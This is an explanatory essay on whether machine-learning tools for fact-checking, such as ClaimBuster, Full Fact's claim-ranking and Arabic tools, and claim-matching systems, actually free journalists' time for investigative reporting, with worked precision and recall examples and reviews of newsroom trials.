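# Does machine learning for fact-checking free journalists for investigative work?

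## How fact-checking is done, and the argument for automating part of it

Fact-checking means establishing whether factual statements are true. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) says it emerged as a separate practice within journalism over roughly the last twenty years, and links its emergence to online news, social media and political polarisation. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) reports that there were 44 active fact-checking organisations in 2014 and almost 100 in 2016. Growth has since stalled, and the number of projects fell in 2024, according to *Show Me the Work*.

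Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and fact-checking organisations have built software to do parts of this work. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Advocates say the software takes over routine tasks, and some add that journalists can then spend the time saved on deeper reporting, including investigations. Software can save time only on tasks that people were already doing, so the argument depends on how fact-checkers spend their working hours.

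### Two kinds of fact-checking, and investigative journalism

The term "fact-checking" covers two jobs. Fact-checkers, at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, research statements that politicians, news outlets or social media users have already made in public, and publish verdicts. In-house checkers review a newsroom's own copy before publication, to catch errors and protect the publisher from liability. According to Warren and colleagues, in-house checkers typically do a subset of the fact-checker's tasks. They don't need to monitor television for claims, for instance, because the claims are already in the article they are checking. Developers have mostly had fact-checkers in mind. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read 100 highly cited research papers and found that 18 per cent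 described helping journalists check public claims, while 4 per cent described helping with checks before publication.

Investigative journalism is original reporting, usually over weeks or months, that uncovers matters of public interest someone would rather keep hidden. According to *Computation + Journalism in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2009), it also compares what ought to happen with what does happen. While a fact-checker starts from a sentence that is already public, an investigative reporter often starts from a broad question without knowing what the answer will look like. For example, Elliot Jaspin of the Providence Journal matched government databases against one another and found convicted drug dealers driving public school buses. *Computational Journalism* (Cohen, Hamilton and Turner, 2011) describes his work and notes that investigative reporters expect plenty of false starts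 and unfounded tips.

Some people do both fact-checking and investigative journalism. Three of the ten professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed gave their occupation as investigative journalist, and two of those were freelancers who had spent at least eight years with fact-checking organisations. So at least some staff could move hours from one kind of work to the other.

### The steps of one check

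Fact-checking begins with monitoring. According to Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021), its staff follow newspapers, political programmes on television and radio, and social media. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers in Central Europe. One went through lists of notorious sources every morning, and some lists contained about 800 social media pages. Fact-checkers in many countries rate monitoring among the hardest parts of the job.

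The team then chooses which claims to check. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and at a large British news organisation. Each morning, Full Fact's team discusses how widely people have shared each claim, who made it, whether it ran on a front page or on page 36, and what harm it could do. An editor at the news organisation applied three tests, which they called spread, severity and amplification. Amplification is the risk that a published check will bring a fringe claim to a bigger audience. One fact-checker had just dealt with a television claim that 90 per cent of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, when the real figure was about 36 per cent. The potential for harm was fairly low because the speakers' advice to get vaccinated was sound,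 but a check was justified because the number had aired on national television and people kept repeating it.

Next, fact-checkers look for an earlier check of the same claim, since politicians repeat themselves. If a recent check exists, there may be nothing left to do. One of the Central European fact-checkers called this search the most cumbersome part of the work, because the earlier check may be in English, French, Italian or German.

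Fact-checkers gather evidence from primary sources, such as official statistics, government and company documents, and original research. Those Hrckova and colleagues interviewed rarely relied on news reports as evidence and never on Wikipedia. They often watched hours of video to establish whether a politician had said a particular thing, many times without result.

Fact-checkers may also ask the speaker for the basis of the claim, or ask officials, who answer slowly because they are careful about their wording. Full Fact tends to read documents first and call experts when a claim is broad or the subject is unfamiliar. The news organisation calls an expert almost by default, since it wants to protect its reputation for impartiality. Either way, someone has to vet the expert's qualifications, past statements and interests. One interviewee described a group that sounded like a climate campaign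 but was a coalition of coal producers.

Reaching a verdict takes judgement even when the figures are public. Cohen, Li and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Computational Journalism*, give the example of Rudy Giuliani, who said in a 2007 debate that adoptions in New York City had risen 65 to 70 per cent while he was mayor. The city made a similar claim by comparing the total for 1996–2001 with the total for 1990–1995. The yearly figures in the same data showed adoptions beginning to slow in 1998, which the six-year totals did not show. PolitiFact would rate such a claim on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while Full Fact sets out the evidence and lets readers decide.

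A Full Fact fact-checker told Procter and colleagues that reviewing a piece takes "virtually" as much work as writing it, because the reviewer rebuilds the whole evidence base. At least three people see every piece, and a complicated one can involve eight or ten. At publication, the news organisation's editor runs the amplification test again, avoids live links to the false material and overlays it with a warning. Full Fact may then ask the person who made the claim to correct the record.

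Estimates of how long a fact-check takes range from hours to days. Hassan and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, say that a typical article takes about one day to research and write. Slides from the University of Texas at Arlington (2016) give hours for finding claims and say research can last days. *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (Adair and Yang, 2014) says that staff at PolitiFact and FactCheck.org spend hours each day searching for claims, and that each claim then takes hours more. These are round numbers from people who were building the software. The one-day figure covers research and writing, so at an organisation with Full Fact's rules, the reviewers' time is extra. Calendar time can be longer still. One check of claims about the drug ivermectin was in progress for months, until the potential harm grew large enough to justify publishing it.

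### How to read a tool's results

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a category, usually by giving it a score. ClaimBuster, which a team at the University of Texas at Arlington began building in December 2014, is a classifier that scores sentences between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to contain a claim worth fact-checking. Paid participants sorted sentences from American presidential debates into non-factual, factual but unimportant, and check-worthy, and the team trained ClaimBuster on the results. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and, with search tools, look things up. A newsroom can use one as a classifier, or have it summarise evidence and propose a verdict.

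Suppose a day's transcripts contain 1,000 sentences, and a fact-checker who read them all would want to check 20. The base rate, which is the share of all the sentences that the fact-checker would want to check, is 2 per cent. The software gives each sentence a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by the newsroom. Suppose it flags 60 sentences, and 15 of them are among the 20 the fact-checker would want to check.

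- Precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, is 15 out of 60, or 25 per cent.
- Recall, the share of wanted items that the software flagged, is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.

The fact-checker now reads 60 sentences instead of 1,000, discards 45 and misses five worth checking. A higher threshold might shorten the list to 20 sentences, 10 of them worth checking, which would raise precision to 50 per cent but lower recall to 50 per cent. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 4 sentences in 1,000 are worth checking, and the software keeps its original threshold and error rates, it catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags about 46 others, so precision falls to about 6 per cent.

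In *The State of Automated Factchecking*, written for Full Fact, Babakar and Moy (2016) wrote that a tool that checks 10 per cent of claims accurately is a gain, whereas one that checks 20 per cent and gets half of them wrong "will cause us work instead of saving us work".

### Who promised what

Journalists and researchers hoped computing would rescue investigative reporting before fact-checking software existed. Hamilton and Turner (2009), in *Accountability Through Algorithm*, reported on a Stanford workshop where the two groups discussed a new field, computational journalism. American newspapers were losing money and staff, and the aim was to lower the cost of "watchdog reporting", which Hamilton and Turner used to mean both investigations and everyday coverage of powerful institutions. Many of the tools they described would work directly on reporters' material, including scanned documents,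 recordings of public meetings and handwritten financial disclosure forms. But they wrote that computational journalism "cannot transform the business situation of contemporary journalism".

Two years later, Cohen, Li and colleagues asked whether computing might become "a savior of journalism's watchdog tradition". They proposed three tools, including one for fact-checking. Another would rerun the database query behind a published story whenever the data changed, and the third would try the same query on other places and periods. Li later led the ClaimBuster project.

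In 2014, Bill Adair and Jun Yang wrote that their goal was to free fact-checkers from "some of the drudgery so they can do more complex (and fulfilling!) journalism". Adair co-founded PolitiFact and taught journalism at Duke University in North Carolina, where Yang, who had been at the Stanford workshop, was a computer scientist. In the same article, they also hoped that journalists would check more claims and that automated checking would spread to sports and weather, which would compete with more complex journalism for the same hours.

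ClaimBuster's developers, Hassan and colleagues, made the narrower promise that a ranked list would let fact-checkers concentrate on the top sentences "without painstakingly sifting" through the rest. They mentioned investigative journalism only to say that its lack of resources leaves harmful claims unchecked. First Draft's *In search of fact-checking's holy grail* (2015) raised an early objection that an editor with a list of claims must still find a journalist to check them and explain why that journalist should not be doing something else.

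Babakar and Moy of Full Fact defined a successful system as one that saves fact-checkers and journalists time and makes fact-checking better at limiting the spread of unsubstantiated claims. They wrote that, with the right investment, practical automated fact-checking was "months, not years, away". On its project page, *Automated Fact Checking* (2016), Full Fact said it did not want to replace fact-checkers. It wanted technology to help with knowing the most important thing to check each day, noticing when someone repeats a known falsehood, and checking closer to real time. All three aims concern fact-checking itself. By 2021 Full Fact was describing fully automated verification as "a (very!) long way from being useful".

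The Duke Reporters' Lab, which Adair ran, raised $1.2 million in grants for automated fact-checking, according to its announcement *New Tech & Check projects will provide pop-up fact-checking*. The lab used ClaimBuster to send fact-checkers daily alerts so that they "do not have to spend time looking themselves", as its *Using artificial intelligence to expand fact-checking* puts it. More recently, *This could save us months of work* (2025), a study of AI in investigative journalism, makes the broader argument that automating repetitive tasks lets journalists focus on better insights and newsworthy stories.

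### Four links

For software that helps with fact-checking to produce more investigative journalism, four things must all be true:

1. The tool does work that people used to do.
2. It still saves time once people have reviewed its output.
3. The newsroom keeps that time, instead of cutting posts or budgets.
4. The time goes to investigations, and not to more checks, quicker checks or other news.

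The relevant measure is net time saved, which is the time a task took by hand minus the time people spend reviewing and correcting the machine's version.

Hours gained for investigations = (hours by hand − hours of review and correction) × share the newsroom keeps × share of that which goes to investigations

A tool that did ten hours of a newsroom's work each week but needed four hours of review would save six hours. If the newsroom kept half of that time and gave a quarter of what it kept to investigations, they would gain 45 minutes a week.

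Automation can be useful without saving journalists time. Full Fact's software analyses tens of thousands of sentences a day, far more than its staff could read. This helps the organisation notice more, but most of that reading frees no hours because nobody was doing it before. Babakar and Moy likewise described the benefit as handling more claims than Full Fact otherwise could. Where a tool does save time, reviewing its output can use up the saving, as their example of the half-wrong tool shows. Learning to use the tool also takes time, and Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024), in *Fact-Checking Automation*, point to earlier research in which larger budgets gave journalists more time to learn. Staff losses can also absorb any time saved. American newsrooms employed 114,000 journalists in 2008 and 88,000 in 2017, and an editor who has lost about a quarter of the staff may need the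 software just to keep existing work going.

Research on the software seldom addresses these questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that 56 per cent of their 100 papers were vague about intended use, often leaving out who would use the system or what would happen to a claim after it was flagged. Few papers offered evidence that the proposed use would work. The goals they recorded include limiting misinformation and making published content more accurate, but not freeing journalists' time. They were coding aims to do with knowledge, so their categories may have missed a labour-saving aim. Even so, a paper that reports only a classifier's precision and recall has no data on how journalists spend their time.

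The strongest claim about time comes from *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2018), which states that work during that year's midterm elections "has proved that algorithms can effectively save journalists considerable time". The paper reports no measurement of hours. Its evidence is interviews and eleven published fact-checks that began with the Duke alerts. Those checks show that the software found some claims worth checking, which is some evidence that it can do part of a person's job. The paper's subtitle also refers to expanding "the production of accountability journalism". Like "watchdog reporting", that phrase covers both a fact-check of a campaign tweet and a six-month investigation, so readers can mistake an increase in fact-checks for an increase in investigations, even when no one has counted the investigations.

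## Finding claims worth checking

Fact-checkers can spend hours a day looking for claims before they start checking any. Software that finds claims for them would replace work they already do, so it has a fair chance of saving them time.

Claim detection means finding the sentences in speech or text that state something checkable. Check-worthiness is a score for how likely a claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time, and most checkable statements are not worth it. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) gives "It rained in Paris yesterday" as an example of a claim too trivial to check. By its criteria, "The government has cut taxes for low-income households" is worth checking because it could influence public opinion.

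### From broadcast to shortlist

Full Fact's system collects newspaper articles, social media posts and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, and it transcribes television, radio and online video. It then splits the text into sentences, processing about a third of a million on a typical weekday, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). Before 2019, Full Fact detected around 100 checkable claims a day, according to interviews by Larraz and colleagues there.

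Next, several classifiers label the material. Full Fact trained one on 10,000 labelled articles to assign each article to one or more of 17 topics, such as health or education. Another sorts claims by type, such as claims about quantities, cause and effect, or the future. Full Fact made it by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from Google, which means training it further on examples of this task. The system discards predictions, since nobody can verify them yet. Full Fact says this labelling cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Other models identify who made each claim.

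The system then scores the remaining claims for check-worthiness and ranks them. ClaimBuster, first trained on debates held between 1960 and 2012, does only this step. In May 2025 Full Fact launched a ranking system built on a large language model. According to the newsletter News Machines, it works in two stages. Keyword lists pick out material on subjects such as energy policy or asylum seekers, and the model then scores each claim. The score depends partly on whether the claim affects many people or only one, and whether it is specific and measurable. The model also looks for personal experiences and predictions, which fact-checkers cannot verify.

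Each morning, fact-checkers see the top claims under topic headings and decide which to pursue. They can also search the system's full collection by phrase, speaker or political party. One morning's list included a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which corrected its own story.

Full Fact has also used a large language model to find health claims in long videos. The tool found vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast, and Full Fact says this saved its fact-checkers "a lot of time". The tool saved up to about two hours, but only if someone would otherwise have listened to the podcast.

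### Ranking claims by likely harm

More recently, Full Fact has added an estimate of how much harm a claim could do. In *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, Nyariki (2025) says the system considers how far the claim is from the truth, whether people would find it plausible and whether they might act on it. A newsroom can set the system to put likely harmful claims first.

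The scoring applies a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. He studied 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, looking for differences between those that contributed to harm and similar ones that did not. He defines harm as a verifiable injury to someone's interests, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief does not count until it has such consequences, nor does a passing emotion.

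Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, explains that users ask three questions in turn:

1. Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantially false understanding? A report that gets the type of aircraft wrong in a crash would not. A report that names the wrong winner of an election would.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? Sometimes one is enough. Many thousands of Americans believed "Pizzagate", a false story about child abuse at a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the place. A damaging consumer boycott needs thousands.
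3. Do the believers have the means and the motive to act, either now or after hearing the claim repeated?

Some claims can do damage even if nobody believes them, such as clickbait that spreads a computer virus, and the model treats these separately.

Software has to rank claims before anyone has checked them, when people may not yet know how wrong they are. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a version for this stage, which Cunliffe-Jones developed with researchers from Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact. Its seven questions are about the harm a claim might do if false. Nyariki, however, lists how wrong a claim is among the factors Full Fact's software uses. Nine months earlier, Full Fact had written that it never uses a model to judge whether a claim is true, because no model could do so reliably. If the harm score does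 include a guess about whether a claim is false, a wrong guess could move a dangerous claim down the list before a fact-checker has seen it.

Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people and organisations to apply the model consistently. He also wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. Better ranking might still lead fact-checkers to more important claims, but they would spend just as long on each one.

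### Why the list has to be short

At Full Fact's volume, even an accurate classifier flags more sentences than the staff could read. Suppose that 300 of a day's 300,000 sentences deserve a check (a base rate of 0.1 per cent), and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest (its false-alarm rate).

- It rightly flags 90 per cent of 300 sentences, which is 270.
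- It wrongly flags 2 per cent of 299,700 sentences, which is about 5,990.
- Its precision is 270 out of about 6,260, or roughly 4 per cent.

At ten seconds a sentence, a person would need more than 17 hours to read everything the classifier flagged that day, so tools rank the sentences and show only the top of the list. Someone can read 50 sentences in less than ten minutes.

A list of 50 can hold at most 50 of the 300 claims worth checking, so its recall cannot exceed 17 per cent, however good the ranking. This may matter little in practice, because Full Fact has 15 full-time journalists, according to News Machines, and they could not check 300 claims a day if each article takes about a day. They need the list to rank the best claims first.

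The software's list of claims leaves out anything said in places the system does not monitor, and keyword lists can miss subjects nobody thought to include. A claim that makes sense only alongside the previous sentence may score badly on its own. Hyben and colleagues found that their models tended to miss implicit or sarcastic claims in informal text and to flag trivial facts in formal text. Full Fact guards against some of these gaps by using its list alongside more conventional monitoring. People therefore still do part of the reading, so the software cannot save all the hours that monitoring used to take.

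### How well the models score

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate in the example above is optimistic. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) tested several models on sentences from the 2016 American presidential debates, of which 26.5 per cent were check-worthy. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, had the same 90 per cent recall as the example, but it flagged 66 per cent of all the sentences, and only 36 per cent of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy. Its false-alarm rate was 57 per cent. With the same error rates on Full Fact's 300,000 sentences, it would flag about 171,000.

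Larger models did better. Amatya and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. On the check-worthy sentences, two large commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.69 and 0.63. Newer models have since replaced both. A smaller, fine-tuned model that a fact-checking start-up already uses scored 0.51. The start-up chose it because running a large model on every incoming claim would have been too slow and expensive.

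The researchers then tried a cheap correction. For each new sentence, their method finds the most similar sentences that people have already labelled, and measures how far the model's scores for those sentences were from the labels. It adds the average error to the new score:

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the similar sentences

People label each sentence 1 if it is check-worthy and 0 if it isn't. The method corrects a model's score for a new sentence by adding the model's average error on similar labelled sentences. If a model gives a sentence 0.8, but also gave 0.8 to three similar sentences labelled 0, the average error is −0.8 and the corrected score is 0. Using ten similar sentences raised the start-up model's F1 from 0.51 to about 0.63, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.63 to about 0.72.

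The remaining errors include missed claims and false alarms. Gemma 3 4B missed "I have no loans from Russia", and the correction lowered that sentence's score further. It also flagged "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state", which is true, easy to check and of no interest, and the correction raised that score. A newsroom relying on the model would have had to find the claim about Russian loans another way.

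Published accuracy can look much better than this. Hyben and colleagues built a collection of 123,722 statements in 16 languages, and their two best fine-tuned models classified 92 per cent of the test statements correctly. The best of the 15 general-purpose language models they tried, all of them now old, classified 79 per cent correctly without fine-tuning. But they had balanced the collection so that half the statements were check-worthy. If the fine-tuned models made mistakes at the same rate on the 300,000 sentences, they would flag more than 24,000 of them, including 276 of the 300 good claims, for a precision of about 1 per cent.

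The overall accuracy of 92 per cent also combines about 97 per cent on formal text with 87 to 88 per cent on informal text. In the formal half, the check-worthy examples came from fact-checking articles and the rest from Wikipedia, so a model could do well partly by recognising Wikipedia's style. For Arabic, accuracy was only 80 to 81 per cent. David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told Larraz and colleagues that a tool's 90 per cent accuracy on paper often measures something different from what fact-checkers need. Full Fact built its own models after the existing ones it tried did not perform as promised.

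All these scores depend on human labels, and people disagree about what is worth checking. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) compares labels from 12 language models with those of a human annotator, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.37 when sorting claims into three categories and 0.48 when deciding only whether a claim was check-worthy. Larger models did not agree with the annotator more than smaller ones did. The score of 0.48 is comparable to the agreement between people in CheckThat! 2021, a research competition on fact-checking. If two people agree no better than that, a model that matched one of them perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

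Newsrooms also differ in which claims they publish checks on. Wikipedia's *Fact checking* cites research by Chloe Lim, then a PhD student at Stanford, who found only 77 statements in common between 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker. This small overlap does not prove that the two teams disagree about which claims are important, since competitors may avoid repeating each other's work. Still, a single score cannot predict what both newsrooms will choose.

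### The Duke alerts of 2018

ClaimBuster had been available free for some time before the Duke Reporters' Lab began using it. Its developers offered a website where anyone could submit text and ran a Twitter feed of high-scoring tweets, but according to Adair and colleagues, no fact-checkers used it routinely. Duke decided to deliver the results to fact-checkers.

The alerts began in January 2018. Student developers wrote programs that collected transcripts and tweets, sent them to ClaimBuster for scoring and emailed the top results to journalists at organisations including PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post. A standard email contained 50 statements, half from the previous day's CNN transcripts and half from about 1,200 to 1,300 tweets by candidates and state parties. Nobody at Duke reviewed the list before it went out.

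Between January and August, the alerts led to 11 published fact-checks by national organisations. Seven appeared in the first three months and only four after that, even though Duke was sending the emails to more people. If Duke sent 50 statements every weekday, it sent about 8,000 in all, or roughly 700 for each published fact-check. The count of 11 includes only fact-checks that Duke could trace directly to an alert, so it may be low.

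Fact-checkers read the emails early on, but they paid them less attention when they were busy, even though the tool was meant to save them time. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Washington Post's fact-checks, was the first to tell Duke about technical faults on at least four occasions, and took an average of 15 minutes to do so. Later he stopped looking every day because he was too busy with the midterm elections. Eugene Kiely, the director of FactCheck.org, still reviewed the alerts "pretty much every day", but looked most closely when work was slow. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, tended not to open them when her team was busy.

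The editors complained mostly about irrelevant claims. On a typical day, a fact-checker had to read about 45 other statements to find the few that stood out. Duke's software could not reliably remove remarks by CNN's own journalists because of transcription errors and the network's outdated online staff lists. The results also included pundits, whom FactCheck.org does not check. Kessler found the tweets too local for a national newspaper. ClaimBuster scored the sentences, but an editor also wanted to know who had said them and whether that person mattered to the publication's readers.

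The emails were also easy to ignore because they opened with the same words every morning. Adair and colleagues compare the effect to "banner blindness", the tendency of web users to stop noticing anything that looks like an advertisement.

In September 2018, Duke tried a different approach with the News & Observer, a newspaper in Raleigh, North Carolina. Each day a journalist at the lab read ClaimBuster's top 50 claims from tweets by the state's politicians. She deleted the irrelevant ones and sent the newspaper a short list, with a note on why each claim might be worth checking. Students had found some of the claims without ClaimBuster. One October morning she sent two claims about proposed amendments to the state constitution, and a reporter chose both the same day.

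Adair and colleagues concluded that automation works best when a person edits the results. Their comparison covers about seven weeks, and the newsrooms and politicians also changed, as did the lab's personal contact with reporters, which increased. The journalist's editing may explain the result, but so may any of these changes. A case from the same autumn offers slightly more direct evidence. The rapper Kanye West tweeted a claim about a Wisconsin company in connection with his visit to the White House, and Duke's automated alerts included it. According to Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel checked the claim after someone at Duke followed up with a personal message to its fact-checkers.

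Duke later applied the idea nationally. In September 2019 a student, Andrew Donohue, began choosing one or two claims for a separate email called "Best of the Bot". The first was a tweet from Joe Biden's campaign about immigration raids under President Obama, which PolitiFact rated "Half True". By July 2020, more than two dozen journalists at eight fact-checking projects were receiving the alerts.

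The editing moved the work of reading through 50 claims from the newsrooms to a journalist at Duke, whose project depended on grants. Having one person read the list for eight newsrooms could save time overall, but a single newsroom that had to hire its own editor to read it would save much less, and might save nothing.

### Chequeabot and the Arabic pilot

Other organisations have used automated claim detection more heavily. Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, launched Chequeabot in 2018 to scan media transcripts for claims. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported in 2019 that roughly one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks began with a claim the bot had found. This figure does not show how much time Chequeado saved, because its staff might have found some of the same claims just as quickly themselves.

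The most detailed evidence about time comes from Full Fact's work with the Arab Fact-Checking Network, which now has more than 35 member organisations across the Middle East and North Africa. Between 2023 and 2025, Full Fact adapted its tools to Arabic, with fact-checkers from the network reviewing the output and helping to improve it. More than 25 organisations used the tools, and 15 of them completed surveys before and after. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) gives the results:

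- Thirteen of the 15 said that the tools significantly accelerated their work.
- Thirteen said they could monitor more media outlets.
- Twelve said they could check speeches and statements live, and seven of these had not been able to do so before.
- Eight said they could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour. Before the pilot, only one had said that monitoring usually took less than an hour a day.

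These answers are much more favourable than Duke's experience, and some of the difference may be real. Full Fact's users could choose their own sources and search by topic or speaker, while Duke sent everyone the same list. Organisations that had been following long speeches by hand also had more to gain from automatic transcripts than an American newsroom that could already read CNN's.

But Full Fact ran the survey on its own product, and when it published the results in 2026 it was seeking funding to restore the service. The answers are users' estimates, and nobody timed the work. At least ten organisations that used the tools did not complete both surveys, and they may have found the tools less helpful. The time figures are also hard to compare, since monitoring the media for a day is a bigger job than extracting claims from an interview. The survey is good evidence that many users found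 the tools faster, but only weak evidence of how many hours they saved.

The network's members published more than 145 fact-checks with the tools' support over four months, or about one and a half per month for each of the 25 organisations. Most of those surveyed could also monitor more outlets, and seven could check speeches live for the first time. Any extra monitoring or live checking would have taken up some of the time saved. Full Fact says the tools left users more time for "verification and analysis". The network belongs to Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, but the published results don't show whether the network's members did more investigations.

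The members lost access to the tools in 2025, when Google cut Full Fact's funding. Nyariki reports that Full Fact had received more than £1 million from Google the year before, directly or through related funds. Full Fact has since offered subsidised licences to American newsrooms and is still looking for money to restore the Arabic service. Rawan Damen, who runs Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, said the loss had returned the network's fact-checkers to "labor-intensive manual workflows".

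## Looking up earlier checks, gathering evidence and proposing a verdict

After choosing a claim, a fact-checker looks for an earlier check of it, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. These steps take most of the time in a check, so software that did them well could save more time than a good morning list of claims does. Mistakes are also more serious at this stage, because a wrong verdict can be published, whereas a bad list wastes ten minutes of reading.

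### Recognising a repeated claim

Claim matching means recognising that a new claim repeats one a fact-checker has already checked. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes fact-checkers who spend an hour on a check before realising that someone else has already done it.

Most matching software turns every claim in an archive of published checks into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the claim's meaning. Claims with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words. When a new claim arrives, the software computes its embedding and retrieves the archived claims with the closest embeddings. Many systems then give a larger model the new claim alongside each retrieved claim, either to rerank the retrieved claims or to decide whether the two claims match. According to *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously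 Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), early systems relied on embeddings to rank claims, and large language models were added more recently.

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which research teams matched social media posts to fact-checked claims. One German post argued that a turnout below 50 per cent would invalidate the "occupier statute" under which foreigners supposedly run the country. The right match was a check of the claim "Germany is an occupied country", which shares almost no words with the post. One successful team translated everything into English, retrieved the 50 nearest claims, reranked them with a large language model and combined the two rankings into a final ten. The team had trained its embedding model to tell right matches from wrong ones, using posts paired with their correct matches and with 20 wrong ones each.

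Numbers and dates make claims particularly hard to match. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match claims checked by PolitiFact with claims checked by Snopes, an American fact-checking site, and two of their pairs show this difficulty.

In the first pair, Snopes checked whether the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro had received $20,832 in "PPP loan forgiveness". PolitiFact checked whether screenshots showed that he had received more than $20,000 in loan forgiveness from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). Evidence that settles the first claim also settles the second.

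In the second pair, Snopes checked the claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and rated it "True". PolitiFact checked the claim that only one person died that day, and rated it "False". Both verdicts are right, but software that copied Snopes's "True" onto the second claim would label a false claim true.

Suppose a simple program compares only the words. It drops small ones such as "the", "only" and "more", then calculates:

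similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in first claim × words in second claim)

- The Shapiro claims have 9 and 14 words left and share 7, so their similarity is 7 ÷ √126, or 0.62.
- The riot claims have 9 words each and share 6, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

The false match scores higher than the true one, so no threshold could accept the true match and reject the false one. Lee and colleagues used a more refined version that gives rare words more weight, and it still matched the riot claims. An embedding can capture that "PPP" and "Paycheck Protection Program" mean the same thing, but it may also place "five people died" close to "one person died", so a person or a second model has to compare the numbers, dates and names.

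In the competition, each system returned ten claims per post and succeeded if at least one was a correct match. The best entry succeeded for 96 per cent of posts when the post and the earlier check were in the same language, and for 86 per cent when they could be in different languages. An ordinary keyword search, run on English translations, succeeded for 81 and 60 per cent respectively. This is a real advance on the search that one Central European fact-checker called the most cumbersome part of the job.

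A newsroom would probably see somewhat worse results. Every post in the test had a match, so the scores don't show how often a system would offer ten irrelevant checks for a claim that nobody had checked. The size of the archive also matters. The best entry found 99 per cent of the Thai matches among 583 claims but 92 per cent of the English ones among 145,287. Peng and colleagues also report that in a sample of 100 links between posts and checks, about 15 depended on something in a picture or video that the post's text did not mention.

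### One verdict, many copies

After a fact-checker publishes one check, matching software attaches it to every later copy of the claim that it recognises. Facebook and Instagram have put warnings on posts that fact-checkers rated false, with a link to the relevant check. Peng and colleagues used those links for their data.

The number of labels is a poor measure of time saved. If a platform puts one verdict on 10,000 copies of a post, it doesn't save anyone 10,000 checks, because no newsroom would have checked each copy separately. The labels do reach more readers, which may matter more than any hours saved. But one wrong match, such as the one between the two riot claims, could put the wrong label on thousands of posts before anyone noticed.

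A tool that Full Fact described in 2021 saved time more directly. It compared tens of thousands of sentences a day with the organisation's recent checks and summarised the most likely repeats for staff to review. If a politician repeated a false figure, Full Fact could ask for a correction without researching the figure again. But the tool also found repeats that staff would otherwise have missed, which gave them more corrections to request.

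### How much work do fact-checkers duplicate?

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, write that Snopes and PolitiFact "matched only 6.5% of claims" between 2016 and 2022. They take this low overlap as a sign that fact-checking organisations don't coordinate. The figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact. Lee's team found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4 per cent) and a Snopes match for 722 of the PolitiFact claims (6.7 per cent).

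These figures are approximate because software found the matches. Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023) gives the method's precision as 0.75 and its recall as 0.69. At those rates, about 560 of the 749 matches were real and the software missed about 250 others, so the true overlap would be about 7 per cent. But the researchers measured those rates on the same claims they had used to choose the threshold, and those claims came from a comparison with only 325 Washington Post articles. An archive of 10,710 articles offers many more chances of a false match. The researchers read the 228 pairs with different ratings and found that 57 were not quite the same claim.

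If each organisation published first about half the time, perfect matching would have spared Snopes about 375 articles in 80 months, or fewer than five a month. At a day per article, that would save about a working week each month across the whole organisation, provided its editors were willing to link to PolitiFact instead of publishing their own checks. They might not be, and Lee and colleagues argue that readers gain confidence when several fact-checkers independently reach the same conclusion.

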